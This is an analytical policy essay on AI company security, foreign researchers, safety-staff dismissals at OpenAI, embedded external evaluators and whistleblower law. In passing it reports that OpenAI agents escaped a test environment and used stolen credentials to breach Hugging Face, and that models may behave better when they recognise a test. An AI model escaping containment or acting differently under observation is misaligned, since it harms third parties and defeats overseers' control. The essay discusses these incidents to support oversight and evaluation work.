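China is trying to recruit researchers whom American companies lose. It has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large research grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). China has had little success with foreigners so far. For every American AI researcher working in China in 2025, 30 Chinese AI researchers worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

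A few returning researchers can matter a lot. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went back to China, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has released some of the best open models, and Anthropic later accused it of copying Claude's outputs. Two others in the sample moved into senior jobs at Chinese technology companies.

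But Chinese companies don't depend on people trained in America. The Hoover Institution studied the 356 researchers named on seven papers by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, and found that over half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. So sending researchers home would strengthen China's companies, but keeping them in America wouldn't stop those companies from making progress. The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* argues that limits on Chinese talent may weaken China but risk doing more damage to the United States. This is plausible for AI, where many Chinese researchers work in America, but nobody has measured the harm to both countries together.

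### Proposals to bar or clear foreign staff

In 2026, Trump administration officials considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order, according to Just Security, which cites The Information. A Commerce Department order on 12 June had much the same effect at Anthropic. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it shut off two models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June but made no commitment about future models or other companies.

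About a week before the order, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, had taken a different approach. It told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". An agency might know, for example, that an applicant's business partner works for a foreign intelligence service, which a company couldn't learn from a normal background check. The agency could give the company a recommendation without revealing its sources. But an applicant rejected on that advice might never find out why, and so couldn't correct a mistake.

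Requiring government clearances would in most cases restrict staff by nationality, because only American citizens can get one, with rare exceptions. Officials would probably also need a new legal basis to demand clearances, since the government issues them for access to its own classified information and most of an AI company's secrets aren't classified. The Institute for Law & AI found that existing clearance and hiring procedures are too slow to bring outside AI experts into government during a crisis. The delays would probably get worse if companies had to clear thousands of employees through the same system.

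Just Security recommends a private version of security clearances that foreign staff could get. Companies would adapt technology control plans, which defence contractors and chipmakers use to set out who may see controlled information and on what conditions. For most employees, companies would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government lists. People who test unreleased models, or who run evaluations for chemical, biological or cyber dangers, would answer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could copy raw weights or disable safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and accept continuing checks, modelled on the government's clearance guidelines.

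Vetting staff individually is better than banning them by nationality because it gives people a chance to show that they aren't a risk, and because the most intrusive checks fall on the fewest people. It would still weigh more heavily on immigrants, who have more foreign contacts to explain. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs passed his vetting, and there is no good evidence on how often vetting catches spies.

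### What American law allows

A company that wanted to exclude Chinese nationals on its own initiative would face serious legal obstacles. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race or national origin, and it protects foreigners working in the United States as well as citizens. In 1973 the Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah* that requiring citizenship isn't automatically discrimination by national origin, but is illegal if it has the purpose or effect of discriminating that way. A company that turned away Chinese citizens while hiring Canadians would be much more open to such a claim than one that required American citizenship for everyone.

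A general citizenship requirement raises legal problems. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers from rejecting citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents because of their citizenship or immigration status. The Act doesn't give the same protection to people on temporary visas, including many AI researchers. Some courts also allow non-citizens to sue private employers under an older civil rights law.

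Both statutes make exceptions for national security. Title VII lets an employer reject an applicant who doesn't meet a security requirement that a statute or executive order imposes on the job. The immigration law allows citizenship requirements that are necessary to comply with a law, regulation, executive order or government contract. So the government could order a company to do much of what would be legally risky for the company to do voluntarily.

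Export rules require some distinctions by nationality, but fewer than a cautious employer might assume. US permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are exempt. For other foreign staff, the Commerce Department goes by the most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer born in Shanghai who is now Canadian counts as Canadian. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly using export rules as a reason not to hire refugees and people with asylum. It dropped the case in 2025, before any court had decided whether the accusation was true.

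A company that needs to show controlled technology to a Chinese national must generally apply for a licence for that person. Just Security explains that exceptions exist for nationals of partner countries but not for China. The application includes the person's résumé, and the company must keep that person away from the controlled work until officials decide. The separate rules for military technology are stricter, and the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. These rules matter for AI companies because a model may produce controlled weapons information during a test, even if nobody knew it would.

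Just Security proposes barring some employees from tests designed to produce such information, but not from models in general. It also recommends that companies log staff prompts to internal models and the models' responses, since a record of opened files would miss information that a model generates on request.

In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must describe the inquiry, get written permission, and let the person request a copy of the report. The right to a copy hampers confidential checks for foreign influence. Just Security suggests that Congress override these state procedures for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. This might help investigators, but a copy of the report is often a candidate's only chance to discover that the investigator confused them with someone of the same name, a real danger with common Chinese surnames.

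### If AI does more of the research

AI companies are handing more of their research to AI agents, so losing people could hurt them less. If the agents keep improving, they might be able to do much of the routine work of the engineers a company excludes.

It matters whether agents replace researchers or make each one more productive. Suppose a company has *n* researchers, each producing an amount *m* with the help of agents, while other agents produce an amount *A* with no human direction. Total output is *nm* + *A*. If the company loses a share *x* of its researchers, the share of output it loses is

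*xnm* / (*nm* + *A*).

If agents produce nothing independently (*A* is zero), losing a fifth of the staff reduces output by a fifth, however productive agents make the remaining staff. The loss falls to a tenth if independent agents produce as much as the staff. As long as people choose most of the tasks and judge the results, agents mainly make staff more productive (raising *m*), which doesn't make experienced researchers much easier to do without.

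AI agents may also make each insider more dangerous. A spy who directs many of them could have them read far more code and documents than one person could, then find and summarise the company's best methods. But the company could log every instruction to its agents, which it can't do with in-person conversations between staff. If it eventually needs fewer researchers, it could also share each secret with fewer people.

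Nationality limits on access to models will affect foreign staff more severely as AI agents do more of the research. When Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to two models in June 2026, they could still do much of their work by other means. If agents come to write most of the code and run most of the experiments, a researcher barred from the company's best models will have very little left to do there.

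## Security rules and open safety research

Compartmentalisation, staff monitoring and confidentiality agreements apply to everyone at an AI company, including the people who study how its models could cause harm. These safety researchers need to publish what goes wrong, let outsiders check their conclusions, compare findings with competitors and warn someone if the company ignores a danger. All of this requires sharing information that a security officer would rather keep inside the company.

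### What safety research needs, and what could leak

A company that treats all unpublished work as secret will also keep its failures secret. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The news embarrassed OpenAI and was useful to anyone running similar tests, but it gave competitors little help in building a model. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts other incidents of agents breaching outside systems that had come to light by September. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

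Outside evaluators need access to models, and often a lot of it. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tasks is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ,

which is about 10 percent for 1,000 tasks and 95 percent for 30,000. But limits meant to stop distillation could also block an evaluator who sends that many questions. A copier would certainly want an evaluator's 30,000 answers, especially if they included the model's raw reasoning. A company can avoid most of this conflict by approving the evaluator's account in advance.

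The evaluator's computers are also a risk. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

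Companies that discuss safety research with each other can put real secrets at risk. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can check this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. Some designs would make the reasoning harder to read, and companies might want to agree not to use them. To negotiate such an agreement, somebody would have to describe the designs to competitors, which would reveal the kind of algorithmic insight that compartmentalisation is meant to protect.

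Employees who want to report a danger face confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Such a promise protects a company's reputation, so dropping it doesn't weaken security. Confidentiality agreements do protect secrets, but the risk of exposing them depends on who receives the report. A regulator can keep technical details confidential, whereas any details a newspaper publishes are available to every intelligence service in the world.

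### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its model weights and most important methods. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with members of the board.

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. In *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, Woo and Palazzolo reported at the time that it was unclear what the two had leaked.

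In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security. He said he had checked it for sensitive material, then shared it with three outside researchers for feedback. By his account, when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said that HR had warned him over the security memo, and that the company told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI told reporters that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, had not led to his firing, and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

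Outsiders haven't seen the document, so they can't tell whether it contained anything a competitor could use. A planning date would have been commercially interesting but wouldn't have helped anyone train a model. The two accounts conflict mainly over motive. A company may have a valid complaint about a document and still enforce its rules more strictly against an employee who has annoyed its leaders. Whatever the motive, OpenAI used a confidentiality rule to fire someone who had been asking for tighter security, which probably discouraged others from reporting weaknesses.

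### The dismissals of October 2026

The second dispute became public on 1 October 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Another, Mikita Balesni, had also worked on that investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI staff had found the recorder in the executive conference room at about the same time, though no public information connects the two events.

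Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, gave a separate explanation for each case:

- Korbak had tried to follow company policy during the METR investigation, when OpenAI was still writing the relevant rules. He said elsewhere that the company told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR.
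- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Balesni had discussed this with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

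All three denied being the source of a September article in The Information about model designs that were supposedly harder to monitor. They pointed out that the article had undermined their efforts to limit such designs.

OpenAI rejected their account. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found violations of clear policies. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct by the three but gave no details and didn't connect it to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

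OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence, such as employment law or protecting the information. But its silence leaves outsiders with three fairly detailed explanations from one side and a general accusation from OpenAI. The explanations also have weaknesses. If the rules for dealing with METR were unfinished, Korbak may have acted in good faith and still shared something that nobody had approved. Wang's case concerns an email account, so it doesn't fit well with Balesni's claim that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above the company's interests.

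The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. Korbak and colleagues wrote that people they used to work with had become afraid to speak. This is plausible, but the three have a stake in the dispute, and nobody has surveyed the staff who stayed. An employee who doesn't know which conversation with an evaluator got a colleague fired may avoid all such conversations, much as Chinese American scientists considered giving up federal grants because they feared making a mistake on a form. The government eventually responded to that fear by making the forms clearer. Korbak and colleagues similarly asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

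### Testing through an interface

The least risky way to let outsiders test a model is to give them an account on a controlled interface. The company can log what they do and remove its usual filters for them if a test requires it. Companies have used this arrangement for years, and evaluators have found dangerous abilities and gaps in safeguards this way.

Testing through an interface works less well for dangers that arise before a model is finished. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company's own staff may use a model internally long before release. The risk at that stage depends partly on how well the company monitors the model, and an evaluator can't tell through an interface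 whether anyone reads the company's alerts. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual.

Apollo Research sells evaluation services and gains from deeper access, but readers can assess its argument without trusting the company. An outsider who sees only the final model can't check what happened during training.

### Evaluators inside the building

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first agreements, with four organisations. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises.

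| Organisation | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some for publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
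| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

The agreements include several controls on access. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI supplies the devices and can screen assessors for security problems and conflicts of interest. Using a company device on a company network removes most of the risk that an attacker will reach the material through an evaluator's own systems.

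Six assessors also add little insider risk. If 300 employees know a secret and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being a spy, the same invented figure as before, the chance of at least one spy is 25.9 percent. Adding six assessors raises it to 26.4 percent. On these assumptions, it's hard to justify tight restrictions on assessors who pass the same checks as staff by espionage risk alone. OpenAI may also worry that assessors will later work for a competitor, but the same is true of its employees.

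Even so, the assessors have much less access than employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

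The ban on unapproved conversations protects secrets, because a casual chat can reveal a method that an assessor doesn't need to know. But it also prevents an employee from telling an Apollo assessor in confidence about a problem that managers have overlooked or hidden. Internal messages are a harder case because they mix safety discussions with product plans and unpublished research. OpenAI could let assessors search the channels used for safety incidents without giving them access to the rest.

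The early results are mixed. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the terms don't meet Altman's promise. The pilots are still running, so their findings are not yet known.

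Deciding first what an assessor should check can reduce the conflict. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors test specific safety claims by the developer. If the claim is that monitors cover every internal use of a model, the assessor needs complete usage records but not the training code. This resembles the "need to know" rule that security officers already apply, except that the claim determines what the assessor needs, so the company can't narrow that access without weakening its claim.

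### Reviewing what evaluators publish

Companies usually want to read an outside report before it appears. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's published principles for assessors, which include time for the company to fix problems before publication. The delay is reasonable if the report describes a weakness attackers could use. Without a deadline, though, a company could delay an embarrassing finding until it no longer matters.

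The reasons a company may remove material are equally important. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce accepted redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an assessor sees inside a company is non-public, so how much Transluce can publish depends heavily on OpenAI's restraint. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because Apollo's best argument for working inside the company is that some of the worst dangers may arise in those models.

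Apollo's agreement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, includes a procedure for handling what employees tell assessors. If an employee says something important, the assessor can ask OpenAI to confirm it formally. Apollo may publish the information if OpenAI confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

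Two other terms make redaction less harmful. Both groups may tell the public when restrictions have affected their conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can then act on evidence withheld from the public, though outsiders can't check whether it does.

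The Corson panel's 1982 proposal was more favourable to researchers than any of these published terms. It gave the government 60 days to request changes but left universities the final right to publish. An AI company has more to lose than a university, so it needs some power to remove real secrets. It could still commit to a fixed deadline and a written reason for each deletion, and let someone outside management settle disputes. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce partly does the last of these by letting Transluce take disagreements to the board's committee.

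### Legal protection for testers

Academics and hobbyists run many useful tests of public models without any agreement with the company, and some discover dangerous behavior. The company's terms of service may forbid these tests, and testers may lose their accounts or fear a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith, follow disclosure rules and avoid harming users.

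People who look for ordinary software flaws already have some protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it fits poorly with testing whether a chatbot deceives its users, which may not involve a security flaw.

A promise of this kind would expose very little, because testers see only what any customer could see. The main danger is that people trying to copy a model would pose as researchers. Companies could require testers to register before sending large numbers of questions, and could refuse protection to anyone who trains a competing model on the answers.

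### Whistleblower law

Ordinary American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, complained in an open letter that many of the dangers they worried about weren't yet illegal. Since 2016, a federal trade secrets law has let people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law.

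California's AI safety law, which took effect in January 2026, goes further. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to state or federal authorities, or to people with authority inside the company. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep those who use it informed. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who comes across a danger may have no protection under it.

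Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with colleagues from both parties in May 2025, would protect employees who report dangers to public safety, even dangers that no law forbids. It would also explicitly cover reports of security failures that could let someone steal AI technology, including warnings like Aschenbrenner's. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues still described federal protection as a set of proposals and urged Congress to expand them.

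Other AI bills haven't advanced much either. In July members of both parties introduced a House bill proposing audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

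Supporters of new laws see the OpenAI dismissals as evidence that such laws are needed. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he probably hears more from people with grievances than from those whose employers listened. His argument is still strong on one point, which is that employees can't rely on a company's promises if the company alone decides whether a disclosure was a safety report or a breach of trust. A court or labour agency could examine the evidence in private and decide instead.

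Neither the California law nor Grassley's bill would clearly have protected Korbak, because METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI. Congress could extend protection to employees who share information with evaluators their company has invited to investigate, as long as they share only what is relevant to the investigation. This would add little espionage risk, since the company would already have checked those evaluators.

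There is almost no public evidence on how well the reporting channels work. Companies don't publish how many reports they receive or what they do about them. California's attorney general must begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries in 2027, which should provide the first data.

### Where secrecy is justified

Some safety findings do help competitors or attackers. Training models on human ratings began partly as safety research on making AI systems do what people want, and later helped turn language models into popular products. Engineers can use tools that reveal what happens inside a model to detect deception, but also to learn why the model fails at mathematics. A paper on evading a company's filters can teach criminals to evade them. Publication also can't be undone, whereas a company that waits can still publish later.

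A company can have a good reason to withhold a particular detail of its safety research for a limited time. The case for delay as a general policy is much weaker, because the company that decides when to publish is also the one that bad news would hurt. During the delay, competitors may repeat a mistake the research has already identified, and the public has to take claims about safety on trust.

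A company could keep secrecy narrow by asking whether each detail would help someone build a stronger model or defeat a safeguard still in use, and whether readers need it to judge the safety claim. How often a model deceived its testers is of very little help to a competitor, and readers can't judge the model without it, so the company should publish it. The company can withhold the exact text that defeats a filter until it has repaired the filter, with a limit such as the 90 days common in software security. Readers seldom need the full training recipe, so the company can keep it secret and let assessors inspect it on site.

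Monitorability is a difficult case because the secret design may itself be the danger. Companies could agree on a test instead of describing their designs to one another. For example, assessors could plant misbehaviour in a model and measure how often a monitor detects it from the model's reasoning. Companies could promise not to deploy any model that scores below a certain level, and each would need to disclose only its score. The test would have to change regularly, or companies would learn to train models to pass it. The test also wouldn't show why a score had fallen. Korbak had been working on that question at OpenAI. Researchers at different companies probably can't answer it together without revealing something about how they build their models.
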